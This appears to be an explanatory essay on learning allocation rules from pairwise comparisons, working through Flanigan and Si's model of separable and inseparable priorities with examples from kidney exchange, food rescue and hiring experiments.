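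Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 online workers which attributes a kidney policy should and should not consider. The researchers sorted the suggestions into categories and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each attribute two values, which made eight types of patient, and recruited 289 other workers to compare them. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem.

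The researchers pooled all 8,092 answers in one Bradley-Terry model instead of fitting a model for each participant, much as developers often pool raters' answers when training language models. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1, the second-ranked type got 0.24, and the lowest-ranked got 0.003. In the form of the model they used, the ratio of two scores gives the odds of choosing one type over the other, so a participant would choose the top type over the second about 81 per cent of the time.

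A score of 0.24 does not mean that the second patient's transplant is worth about a quarter as much as the first's. Noothigattu and colleagues say that using these scores as measures of value is arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues were aware of the problem, so their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among matchings of that size. Participants had never compared two patients of one type with three of another, so the researchers thought it wrong to use the scores for such trade-offs.

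Even a tie-break goes beyond what the participants said, because it compares sets of patients rather than individual patients. Suppose one matching includes a top-ranked and a bottom-ranked patient, and another includes two patients of the second-ranked type. The scores add up to 1.003 for the first matching and 0.47 for the second, so the first wins. Freedman and colleagues also tried scores that kept the same order but fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. With those scores, the second matching would win by 1.998 to 1.993. But the two sets of scores led to very similar results in their simulations, so cases like this seem to have mattered little.

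In simulations of five years of daily matching, the algorithm without the scores matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type. With the scores, it matched about the same percentage overall, but it matched top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as bottom-ranked ones. Most of the difference occurred among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The participants had chosen between two patients at a time, and the researchers didn't ask them whether they wanted this overall result. Other researchers have asked people to compare whole policies, such as those for COVID-19 triage.

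### Who chooses the options

People who answer comparisons can choose only from the options they are given. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* makes this objection using the school assignment system that San Francisco introduced in 2011. Families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm gave them places as high on their lists as it could. Pairwise comparisons have the same limit as these ranked lists.

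Every family had the same options in theory, but a lack of school buses ruled out many schools for parents without a car or time to travel. An African American parents' council wanted good programmes in its members' own neighbourhoods, which families could not express by ranking the existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

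People can help decide what the questions are about, as well as answer them, and *WeBuildAI* provides some evidence for this. The features in its comparisons came from earlier interviews with the same kinds of people, and participants could write their own rules, retrain their models and set the weight of each group's vote. One volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing his rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter, then used new comparisons to check whether he could stick to that.

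The researchers made the final selection of features, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out the type of organisation and its address because these might prompt biased answers. Eight of the 23 participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out after one or two sessions. The final algorithm still used their models, although they never got to choose between a learned model and a handwritten one. The comparisons covered only which organisation should get a donation, so a participant who thought the real problem was a shortage of drivers could say so in an interview but not in a comparison.

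So participants had real influence on the rule, within limits that the researchers and the non-profit set. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) found that such limits are common, based on a review of 80 papers on participatory AI and interviews with 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not give them power over the main design decisions. The San Francisco critique accepts that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and cites the food project as an example. For school assignment, it recommends public deliberation as well, including about which factors families should be able to weigh.

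### What reached real use

San Francisco's system actually assigned children to schools, but it used families' rankings directly instead of learning a rule from comparisons. The three projects that learned rules from comparisons tested them in simulations. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their implementation as a proof of concept, and no car used it in their study. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange without involving medical experts, patients, donors and others in the process.

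The food project came closest to deployment. Lee and colleagues built their tool into 412 Food Rescue's existing software and had participants try it out, but they had yet to deploy it in the field, which was their next step. It is unconfirmed whether dispatchers later used it for real donations. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, human dispatchers routed every rescue on 412 Food Rescue's platform in 2023, a total of 43.5 million pounds of food.

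*RescueLens* (2025) describes a more recent tool at 412 Food Rescue, which uses a language model to sort feedback from volunteers. It has been in use since May 2025 and has analysed more than 1,200 comments. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes another, which deals with uncertainty about whether volunteers will collect and deliver the food. Neither tool uses comparisons to learn who should receive a donation.

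The platform's stated policy is to support dispatchers' judgement, not replace it. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* gives the example of a dispatcher who knows that a local house of worship serves many people with particular dietary needs. Almost all participants in the food project also wanted a person to make the final decision, often because a dispatcher might know something that wasn't among the eight features.

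## The conditions under which local comparisons are enough

In the food, car and kidney projects, researchers learned scores from local comparisons and assumed those scores described what people wanted from the whole rule. Flanigan and Si work out when that assumption is justified. They model how someone with wishes about a whole rule would answer a question about one case, and show what conditions those wishes must meet for a score-based choice model to describe the answers and lead to the best rule.

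### Priorities and weights

In the model, a person judges rules by one or more *priorities*. Each priority j ranks all the possible rules, with ties allowed, and a utility u_j(F) expresses rule F's position in that ranking as a number. Under any priority, the utilities of two rules differ by at most 1. Each priority has a weight ω_j for its importance to the person, and the weights add up to 1.

When a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, a person might want it to save the larger group, save members of their own family, and spread the harm fairly across society. Flanigan and Si measure the first priority by how often the car's decision rule saves the larger group. If it does so in 15 of 20 equally likely cases, its utility for that priority is 0.75.

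The weighted total for a rule is

U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ω_m u_m(F).

The "best" rule is the one with the highest total, and a rule's regret is how far its total falls below the highest. Flanigan and Si use the total because it matches existing models and makes losses easy to measure. They do not claim that the person would like this rule best.

### How a person would judge one case

Suppose the question is whether the rule should choose output A or output B in case x. Start with any background rule F, and write F_{x→A} for the rule that chooses A in case x and copies F everywhere else. According to priority j, the gain from choosing A is

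Δ_j(F) = u_j(F_{x→A}) − u_j(F_{x→B}).

A positive gain favours A and a negative one favours B. Each priority has one gain for every background rule, but the person can give only one answer, so they must summarise the gains, perhaps by taking the average or the largest. Flanigan and Si allow any method whose result doesn't depend on the order in which the background rules are listed and, if the gain is the same under all of them, equals that gain.

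The next step is to add up the evidence for each output separately. The evidence for A, s+, is the sum of the weighted gains from the priorities that favour A:

s+ = the sum over all priorities of ω_j × (the summarised gain from choosing A, or 0 if that is negative).

Swapping A and B gives s−, the evidence for B.

The earlier example of two kidney patients shows why it helps to keep the two sums separate. If each feature is a priority, with weights of 0.7 for life years and 0.3 for dependents, A's lead of 0.4 in life years gives s+ = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and B's lead of 0.7 in dependents gives s− = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, 0.07.

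### Decision, conflict and indifference

The total evidence is r = s+ + s−, and the net evidence is k = s+ − s−. Two thresholds determine the person's state of mind:

- If r is below the first threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If r reaches the first threshold but the size of k is less than the second threshold times r, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person has a clear preference, for A if k is positive and for B if it is negative.

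With both thresholds at 0.25, three pairs of values give three different results.

| s+ | s− | Total, r | Net, k | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prefers A |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Indifference |

In the first row, a decision requires net evidence of at least 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the net evidence is 0.40. In the second row, a decision requires about 0.21, but the net evidence is only 0.05. In the third row, the total is too small for the person to care either way.

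The conflict test is relative. At a threshold of 0.25, a conflict is resolved only if one side has at least five-thirds as much evidence as the other, regardless of the total. Raising the stakes equally on both sides therefore never resolves a conflict.

By this test, the choice between the two kidney patients is a conflict, since 0.28 is only four-thirds of 0.21. Suppose two other patients have the same number of dependents and differ by 0.1 in life years. The evidence is 0.07 for one patient and zero for the other, so the person is indifferent. The score difference is 0.07 in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same 67 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient.

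Flanigan and Si also allow for noise in the answers. When r reaches its threshold, and the second threshold is 0.25, a person answers "A" with probability h(β(k − 0.25r)), answers "B" with probability h(β(−k − 0.25r)), and otherwise reports conflict. With β at 10, someone comparing the original two patients would choose A 37 per cent of the time, choose B 13 per cent of the time and report conflict 50 per cent of the time. If both thresholds are zero, conflict and indifference disappear, and the chance of choosing A is h(βk), which is 67 per cent for these patients, as before.

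The idea that choices are hardest when competing values are about equally strong comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model. In *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, Tetlock (1984) writes that people can settle a conflict between unequal values by playing down the weaker one or playing up the stronger. When the values are about equal, people have to think harder, first recognising the separate considerations and then working out how to reconcile them.

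Tetlock tested this using confidential interviews with 89 members of Parliament. Trained coders rated the complexity of their statements. Moderate socialists reasoned in the most complex terms, followed by moderate conservatives and then the extreme groups on both sides. This order fits the prediction that people who value freedom and equality about equally must think harder about policy. But Tetlock based that prediction on an earlier analysis of what each ideology values, and complex speech is only indirect evidence of conflict. The study therefore supports the general idea behind the second threshold but not its exact form.

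### Perfectly separable priorities

A priority is *perfectly separable* if, for every question, the gain Δ_j(F) does not depend on the background rule F. The person's preference on each question then has the same direction and strength under every background rule, so they have nothing to summarise across background rules.

Saving the larger group as often as possible passes this test. Suppose there are 20 equally likely cases. If the rule saves the larger group in 12 of the first 19, choosing the larger group in the remaining case raises the rule's utility from 12/20 to 13/20. If it does so in only 3 of the 19, its utility rises from 3/20 to 4/20. The gain is 0.05 either way. The priority of saving as many lives as possible is also perfectly separable, because saving five people instead of two gains three lives whatever happens in the other cases.

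A gain of 0.05 cannot reach a threshold of 0.25, and the gain would be even smaller with more cases. The thresholds therefore make sense only if they also shrink as the number of cases grows, or if the gains don't shrink. In their simulations, Flanigan and Si keep the gains from shrinking by measuring them within a single case, as in the kidney figures above.

Whether a priority is perfectly separable can depend on how it is scored. Flanigan and Si mention a stricter version of saving the larger group, in which a rule scores 1 if it saves the larger group in every case and 0 otherwise. The choice in one case then affects the score only if the rule saves the larger group in all 19 others. Of the 524,288 ways to decide those 19 cases, one gives a gain of 1 and the rest give no gain. This priority never favours the smaller group, but the gain from saving the larger one depends on the other decisions,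 so the priority is not perfectly separable.

If the strict version were someone's only priority, local comparisons could still lead to the right rule, because every answer would favour the larger group at least slightly. Problems arise when another priority competes with it. Suppose the strict version has a weight of 0.9 and saving relatives has a weight of 0.1. A relative is in the smaller group in one of the 20 cases, and no relatives appear in the others.

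For a person who averages over background rules, the evidence for saving the larger group is 0.9/524,288, or about 0.000002, and the evidence for saving the relative is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The person's answers therefore favor the relative, and the learned rule saves the larger group in only 19 cases. By the person's weights, that rule is worth 0.1, while a rule that always saves the larger group is worth 0.995. Someone who went by the largest gain instead of the average would have favored the larger group.

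The distinction between a steady direction and a steady strength is older than this model. In multiattribute value theory, analysts score options that differ in several attributes, such as jobs that differ in salary, location and prestige. A decision rule is also such an option, with its output in each case as one attribute. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) gave conditions under which an analyst can measure each attribute's value separately and add the results. One of them, *difference independence*, requires an improvement in one attribute to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Perfect separability requires the same of a case.

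*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) shows how comparisons can mislead when the value of improving one attribute depends on the level of another. In one example, the value of a life is its quality multiplied by the square root of its length, with spending held constant. Better health is always an improvement, but raising quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 unit of value to a life of 4 more years and 2.5 units to a life of 25 more years. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6. But for the sum of separate scores for quality and length to reproduce the person's true ranking, the halfway point has to be about 0.45. Using 0.6 can put the options in the wrong order, even though the person answered sensibly.

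### The theorem and its proof

Flanigan and Si's main result here, Theorem 2.3, is that score-based choice models are exactly the special case of their model in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. Every set of scores corresponds to a person who meets these conditions, and vice versa. The two descriptions give the same probability for every answer and the same best rule.

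Going from scores to priorities is the easier half. Give the person a single priority whose utility is the sum of the scores of everything the rule does:

u(F) = the sum over all cases x of V(x, F(x)).

If two rules differ only in case x, their scores in all other cases cancel, which leaves V(x, A) − V(x, B). This difference doesn't depend on the background rule, so the priority is perfectly separable. Since the thresholds are zero, the chance of choosing A depends only on this difference, as it does in the score-based model.

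In this half of the proof, one priority is enough to reproduce any set of scores, so a researcher can't tell from the answers alone whether a person has one priority or several that add up to the same scores. If the researcher reports separate weights for life years and dependents, that division comes from the chosen features.

To go from priorities to scores, pick any starting rule F⁰ and define the score of output y in case x as

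V(x, y) = the sum over all priorities of ω_j × u_j(F⁰_{x→y}).

A's score minus B's score is then the weighted sum of each priority's gain from choosing A over B. When the priorities are perfectly separable, this sum equals the net evidence k, so the answers match again.

It remains to show that the highest-scoring output in each case gives the best rule overall. The proof changes the starting rule F⁰ into some other rule F one case at a time. Say the two rules differ in three cases. Changing the first raises the total utility by 0.2, changing the second lowers it by 0.1, and changing the third raises it by 0.3, so F is better than F⁰ by 0.4. By the time the second case changes, the first has already changed, so the background is no longer F⁰. But a perfectly separable priority gives the same gain against any background, so each gain is the one a local comparison would measure starting from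 F⁰. In symbols, for each priority,

u_j(F) − u_j(F⁰) = the sum over all cases x of [u_j(F⁰_{x→F(x)}) − u_j(F⁰)].

The quality of a whole rule is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one from each case, so maximizing it means maximizing each contribution.

This step fails in the earlier example of two goods and two recipients. The starting rule gives both goods to b, and the person only wants each recipient to get one. Moving either good alone to a is a gain of 1. These gains add up to 2, but moving both goods to a is no improvement, because b is then left with nothing.

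As the earlier variant of this example showed, a score-based model can fit the answers perfectly even when the theorem's conditions fail, so a good fit doesn't confirm that the conditions hold.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a person meets both conditions and a researcher can ask them every possible question any number of times. The share of "A" answers to each question will then approach h(βk). A researcher who uses the right noise function h can recover the differences between the scores from these shares, up to a common scale, and so find the best rule.

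If the researcher is free to choose any rule, even the exact shape of h doesn't matter, because they need only find the output in each case that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other output. The strength of the preferences matters when the choice of rules is limited. Suppose a hospital will accept only "always choose the younger patient" or "always choose the patient who has waited longer". In one case the participant prefers the younger patient by 0.3, and in another they prefer the patient who has waited longer by 0.1. If these are the only two cases, the first rule is better by 0.2. With β at 10, the participant would choose the younger patient 95 per cent of the time in the first case and the patient who has waited longer 73 per cent of the time in the second. The researcher needs the right h to turn those percentages into 0.3 and 0.1.

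Strength of preference is a contested idea. Smith and Dyer recount the complaint that no actual choice corresponds to a judgement that one improvement is bigger than another. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him for such a judgement, he would ask what it meant. In a score-based model, strength does have an observable effect, since stronger preferences produce more consistent answers. But people may also answer inconsistently because they are tired or confused, and this would appear in the model as a weak preference.

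No real survey comes close to unlimited answers. A participant who answers 60 questions about patients with ten two-valued attributes sees about one in 9,000 of the possible pairs. The simulated participants described earlier met every condition of the theorem, but the learned weights were still off by a total of 0.16 after 100 questions. Flanigan and Si prove that errors adding up to ε cause at most 2ε of regret, which is 0.32 here. The average loss in the simulations was far smaller.

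More answers would reduce that error, but they wouldn't correct a poor choice of features. The theorem allows every output in every case to have its own score, whereas a practical model builds the scores from a short list of features. If participants care about dependents and the model leaves them out, it may give extra weight to age because patients of certain ages are more likely to have children. The theorem also assumes that a person's priorities and weights stay the same. If they change between sessions, one set of scores can't represent the answers from both sessions.

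### Assumptions a critic could reject

The weighted sum implies that enough of one priority can always make up for a loss in another, and some people reject that. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, distinguish trade-offs that people find difficult from those they find morally offensive even to consider, such as putting a price on a child. In the pilot research they describe, people reacted with anger and disgust to decision-makers who applied market rules to body organs or citizens' rights, and wanted nothing to do with those decision-makers.

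Flanigan and Si can approximate an overriding priority by giving it nearly all the weight. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the second priority wins only if its gain is more than 99 times the first priority's loss. A gain of 1 against a loss of 0.005 meets that condition, so the model still allows a trade that the person considers forbidden. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their model has no separate category for non-negotiable values.

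It is less clear how much this matters for kidney allocation, because the research on taboo trade-offs mostly concerns exchanging something sacred for money, while choosing between two patients means weighing one life against another. Guzmán and colleagues, whom Flanigan and Si cite, argue that people do weigh moral values against each other and reach coherent compromises.

A critic could also object to the order of the steps. In the model, the person summarises over background rules within each priority, then combines the priorities. Flanigan and Si argue that this is more natural because the person tracks only one number per priority, not one for every background rule. But the order can change the result. Suppose there are two goods, and someone gives equal weight to sharing them out and to keeping them together because they work better as a pair. If a gets the second good, sharing them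 out means giving the first to b, and keeping them together means giving it to a. If b gets the second good, the reverse is true.

Averaging within each priority first gives zero for both, so the person is indifferent according to the model. Combining the priorities first gives evidence of 0.5 on each side under either background, which is a conflict. Conflict seems the more accurate description, since this person cares a great deal about what happens. The order makes no difference if every priority is perfectly separable, so the theorem still holds, but the objection affects the model's predictions for people with at least one priority that isn't.

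Flanigan and Si also treat the cases, and how often each occurs, as fixed in advance. In the Pittsburgh food project, each decision changed later cases, because one feature was the time since an organisation's last donation. Sending food to a pantry made it a weaker candidate for the next donation. A participant who took this into account would need to know the rest of the rule to judge even one donation.

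The condition that the order of the background rules makes no difference also has a drawback, because it makes all of them count equally, including absurd ones. A participant is more likely to imagine the other cases going roughly as they do now. Lacy (2001), in *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*, takes this view of opinion polls. When someone's preference on one issue depends on the outcome of another, their answers may change with their perception of the status quo and with the order of the questions.

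Two survey experiments in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) confirmed that question order affects people's answers. Preferences on one issue that depended on other issues explained the effect, while political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. If a kidney survey worked the same way, a participant who had just given three kidneys to younger patients might answer the fourth question differently than if it had come first.

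## Priorities about the whole rule, which local comparisons can miss

Someone who wants a rule to save as many lives as possible can judge each case by itself. Someone who wants kidneys shared fairly between two groups can't, because which patient would make the overall split fairer depends on who gets the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si call a priority of this sort *inseparable*. On a question about case x, priority j is inseparable if it favours output A under some background rule F and output B under another background rule G:

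u_j(F_{x→A}) > u_j(F_{x→B}), but u_j(G_{x→A}) < u_j(G_{x→B}).

The priority is *perfectly inseparable* if choosing A gains a fixed amount δ under exactly half of the background rules and loses δ under the other half.

Some priorities are neither perfectly separable nor inseparable. For example, with the strict version of saving the larger group, the background rule affects how strong the preference is but never its direction.

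### Three ideas of fairness

Several common ideas of fairness are inseparable. *Egalitarianism* holds that nobody should end up with too little. It scores a rule by how well the worst-off recipient does:

u(F) = 2 × the average benefit per case to the recipient who gets least under F.

(The 2 only makes the numbers in the example below convenient.) *Proportionality* holds that each group should receive a set share, α, of the total:

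u(F) = −(the sum over all groups of (the group's share under F − α)²).

*Equal treatment* means that two cases should get the same result if they differ only in something like a patient's race. Its utility is the fraction of such pairs that the rule treats alike.

Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable on every question if there are at least three recipients and every two of them compete for every good. Suppose a and b are competing for a good, and under the background rule a loses every other contest while everyone else wins at least one. Then a is the only recipient with nothing, so only giving the good to a helps the worst-off recipient. Swapping a and b gives a background rule under which egalitarianism favours b.

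The result can fail when a rule chooses between groups of people. If the worst-off person is always in both groups or in neither, both choices help them equally.

### Why the evidence cancels

The earlier example of two goods and two recipients, a and b, allows four rules. If the goods are equally valuable, the rules score as follows under egalitarianism.

| First good | Second good | Utility |
|---|---|---|
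| a | a | 0 |
| a | b | 1 |
| b | a | 1 |
| b | b | 0 |

The gain from giving the first good to a over b depends on who gets the second. If the second goes to b, choosing a raises the utility from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. If the second goes to a, choosing a lowers the utility from 1 to 0, a gain of −1. Two of the four background rules give the second good to b and two give it to a, so the gains from choosing a are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The gains from choosing b are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same four numbers in a different order.

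A person who averages gets zero for both recipients, and a person who goes by the largest gain gets 1 for both. Any other method that ignores the order in which the background rules are listed also gives a tie. The same is true of the question about the second good. So someone who cares only about equality will answer both questions at random, even though they have a firm view about the four rules.

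No set of scores could represent that view. Suppose each recipient had a score for each good, and a rule's total were the sum of the two scores it uses. The two rules that share the goods would then have the same combined total as the two that don't, because each pair uses all four scores once. But the utilities in the table add up to 2 for the rules that share the goods and 0 for the rules that don't.

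The gains and losses also cancel when there are more goods. With 20 equal goods, the gain from giving one to a is 0.1 if a has nine or fewer of the other 19, and −0.1 if a has ten or more. Each case covers exactly half of the 524,288 ways to assign the other goods. With an odd number of goods, the gain is zero under some background rules, so egalitarianism no longer meets the definition of perfectly inseparable, but the remaining gains and losses still cancel.

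Proportionality with equal target shares cancels in the same way. In an example for equal treatment, patients a and a′ differ only in race. Patient a competes with a third patient, b, for a kidney in one case, and a′ competes with b in another. Equal treatment requires a and a′ to both win or both lose. It therefore favours a in the first case under the half of the background rules where a′ wins the second, and b under the half where a′ loses.

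### A priority that vanishes from the model

Most people have more than one priority, so their answers will rarely be purely random. Flanigan and Si ask what a researcher would learn about someone who has both perfectly inseparable priorities and others. They set the thresholds for conflict and indifference to zero, so the person always picks an option.

Their Theorem 3.3 shows that removing all the perfectly inseparable priorities and scaling up the remaining weights to add up to 1 leaves the answers to every local comparison the same, except that the noise parameter β may have to change. The proof extends the cancellation above. A perfectly inseparable priority adds equal amounts to the evidence for each output, and the chance of an answer depends only on the difference in evidence. The theorem holds even if people don't combine priorities with a weighted sum, as long as adding one priority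 doesn't change how the others trade off against each other.

Suppose recipient a is a relative of the participant, who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The family priority scores a rule by the share of goods that a receives, so giving either good to a raises that score by 0.5. The equality terms cancel, leaving net evidence for a of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With β at 10, the participant answers "a" about 62 per cent of the time. Someone who cares only about family has net evidence of 0.5, and with β at 1 they also answer "a" about 62 per cent of the time. The researcher therefore can't tell a committed egalitarian from someone who cares only about family but answers carelessly.

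If the researcher knew that β was 10, they could infer from the 62 per cent that family had a weight of only 0.1. But local comparisons reveal only the product of β and the net evidence, so collecting more of them won't separate the two.

The theorem has two corollaries. The first applies to any fitting method, such as maximum likelihood, that chooses a score-based model whenever one matches the answers. If the person's other priorities are all perfectly separable, then with unlimited data the method will find a model that reproduces every answer frequency exactly but does not include the missing priority. In the example, the model contains only the family priority, and the rule derived from it gives both goods to a.

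| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to a | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both goods to b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The learned rule has a regret of 0.85, close to the worst rule's 0.95. In general, if family has weight ε, the learned rule's regret is 1 − 3ε/2 and the worst rule's is 1 − ε/2. (The paper's main text gives 1 − ε for the worst rule, but the calculation in the appendix gives 1 − ε/2.) The more the participant cares about equality, the worse the learned rule serves them. Giving both goods to a is the best rule only if family has a weight of at least two-thirds.

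The second corollary shows that even a researcher who knows that the participant may care about equality, and knows exactly how to score it, can't estimate its weight from local comparisons. Any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is consistent with the answers. A weight of exactly 1 would be detectable, because the participant would then be equally likely to choose either option in every comparison.

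If the participant also has two perfectly separable priorities, such as family and need, the researcher can still learn how much one matters relative to the other, but not how much the two together matter compared with equality.

### A priority that looks like a different one

Most inseparable priorities don't cancel exactly. The participant from earlier wants the goods shared but thinks a should get somewhat more than half, say a target share of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. If a's share of the goods is p, proportionality gives the rule a utility of −(p − 0.6)² − ((1 − p) − 0.4)², which simplifies to −2(p − 0.6)².

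| Rule | Share for a | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to a | 1 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| One good each | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Both goods to b | 0 | −0.72 | 0.70 |

If the other good goes to b, choosing a gains 0.70. If it goes to a, choosing b gains 0.30. A participant who averages over the background rules has net evidence of 0.20 for a on both questions, and one who compares the largest gains has net evidence of 0.40. Both participants lean towards a on each question, so the researcher infers "always a".

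With β at 10, the participant who averages says "a" 88 per cent of the time, so the answers look confident and the fitted model treats them as a strong preference for a. If the target share for a is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the learned rule's regret rises to 0.48, close to the worst rule's, which falls to 0.52.

This kind of priority can also prevent the researcher from correctly measuring another one. Suppose b is now the participant's relative, and the weights are 0.8 for proportionality and 0.2 for family. Family contributes 0.10 of evidence for b, but proportionality contributes 0.16 for a, so the answers still favour a. The learned rule gives the relative nothing, although giving each recipient one good would have served both of the participant's priorities better.

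This can happen even when the target share isn't above one half. Suppose an egalitarian is asked about 20 equal kidneys, four of which are compatible only with a. For each of the 16 contested kidneys, a gets ten or more of the other 19 under about 85 per cent of the background rules, because a is certain to get those four. A participant who averages over the background rules therefore leans towards b each time. Each answer is reasonable given that the rest are undecided, but the learned rule gives all 16 to b and only four to a, whereas the participant's best rules give each recipient ten.

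In these examples, the answers contain information about the inseparable priority, and a researcher who knew how to score that priority might be able to work out its weight. But a score-based model fits the answers as a fixed preference for one recipient. Flanigan and Si suggest fitting models that take the person's stated priorities into account, but they leave the details to future work.

### Whether the answers give any warning

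A score-based model that fits badly may be a sign of an inseparable priority. Flanigan and Si point out that such priorities can produce preferences that form a cycle, or differences in strength that no set of scores could match. Whether this happens depends on how the person summarises over background rules.

It never happens with someone who averages. We can score each output in each case by the person's weighted total, averaged over every possible way of deciding the other cases. The net evidence on any question is exactly the difference between two of these scores, so a score-based model fits perfectly whatever the person's priorities are. In each case, the rule derived from this model chooses the output that would be best on average if all the other cases were decided at random. They won't be, so this can be a bad choice when the priority is inseparable.

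People who go by the largest gain can produce a circle. Suppose a good can go to A, B or C, and there are three equally common ways to decide the other cases. A participant with a single priority assigns these utilities:

| Other cases | Good to A | Good to B | Good to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided the first way | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decided the second way | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Decided the third way | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

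Choosing A over B can gain at most 1, while choosing B over A can gain at most 0.5, so the participant favours A over B. By the same reasoning, they favour B over C and C over A. No scores fit all three preferences, and a researcher could easily attribute the pattern to carelessness.

### If people assume a particular background

The theorem depends on every background rule having the same weight. If people instead answer with the status quo in mind, as Lacy suggests they do in opinion polls, the weights differ and the evidence for equality no longer cancels out.

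Suppose the participant with weights of 0.9 for equality and 0.1 for family knows that both goods currently go to a. When asked about either good, they assume a will get the other, so they answer "b". With net evidence of 0.85 each time, they would almost never answer otherwise. Their answers now strongly reflect the equality priority, but the learned rule gives both goods to b and has a regret of 0.95. That is worse than the rule learned when equality had no effect on the answers.

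Each answer describes a change that would be good if nothing else changed, but the researcher has made both changes at once. If current practice already gave each recipient one good, the same participant would answer in line with it, and the learned rule would be right. More generally, people who picture their best rule being applied to all the other cases won't want to depart from it in any one case. Apart from noise and ties, their answers will therefore reproduce that rule, but people who could picture it in full could simply describe it.

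This objection limits the theorem, because a priority that would otherwise cancel can affect people's answers if they assume a particular background. But it doesn't fix the method, because the researcher still doesn't know what each participant assumed, and a score-based model still treats every answer as if the assumption didn't matter.

### If the question states the rest

The researcher can remove the guesswork by including the background in the question. Someone who wants the goods shared has a clear answer to "Recipient a is getting the second good. Who should get the first?" In this small example, the question is now a choice between two complete rules.

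With 20 goods there are 524,288 background rules, too many to describe, but the participant may not need all the details. An egalitarian choosing between two recipients of equal goods cares only about how many each has received. The background rules then reduce to 20 possible totals, since a can receive anywhere from 0 to 19 of the other goods.

The researcher can then make the total a feature of the case, as Lee and colleagues did when they showed people how many donations each organisation had received in the past three months. A model that learns to favour whichever recipient has received less will even out the totals over time. With two goods, it gives one to each recipient, as the egalitarian wants. In the example with 20 kidneys, it would stop giving kidneys to b once b had caught up.

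This fixes much of the problem for rules that make decisions one after another and keep a record. But the researcher has to know which total to show, and no total is enough to judge equal treatment, because the participant needs to know what happened in the matching case.

Stating the background also leaves a problem when two decisions have to change together. For patients a and a′, who differ only in their race, a participant might give equal treatment a weight of 0.8 and a medical priority the other 0.2. A rule's score on the medical priority is the share of the two cases in which a or a′ gets the kidney. If b currently gets the kidney in both cases, the weighted total is 0.8. It would rise to 1 if a and a′ both got it, but fall to 0.1 if only one of them did.

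If the participant is told that a′ will lose to b, they say that a should lose too, and if they are told that a will lose, they say the same about a′. Both answers are correct, but a researcher who tries one change at a time will never find the better rule. To find it, the researcher has to ask about changing both cases together.

### How people judge one choice and several

These arguments show what would happen if people held inseparable priorities. Experiments on hiring suggest that many people do choose differently when they can see how a whole set will turn out. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 online participants, randomly assigned to choose either one member of a group or several.

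In the first, participants imagined hiring for a technology company. Everyone read all five job descriptions, but some filled one job and others filled all five. Each job had three candidates, at least two of them men, and the candidates were the same in both conditions. Participants who filled one job chose a woman 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for those who filled all five.

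| What participants chose | Participants | Women chosen, one choice | Women chosen, several choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for a technology company | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| Staff, followed by a question about diversity | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Staff, with nothing said about diversity | 1,038 in this row and the next | 15.0% | 25.3% |
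| Staff, for a company that "strongly values diversity" | | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| Team leader for a real business competition | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers for a real conference | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

The difference in the third row narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment with authors has the most informative design. Participants mentally ranked 25 authors, eight of whom were women. One group then reported their top five, while each person in the other group reported only the author in one of those five places, chosen at random. If the task hadn't affected the rankings, both groups should have named women equally often.

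Chang and colleagues also found that fatigue doesn't explain the effect, which persisted when people who made one hiring choice also made four unrelated choices. When the researchers reversed the candidates' genders, so that most were women, people who made one hiring choice picked fewer men. This suggests the effect is about the gender mix of the group rather than women in particular.

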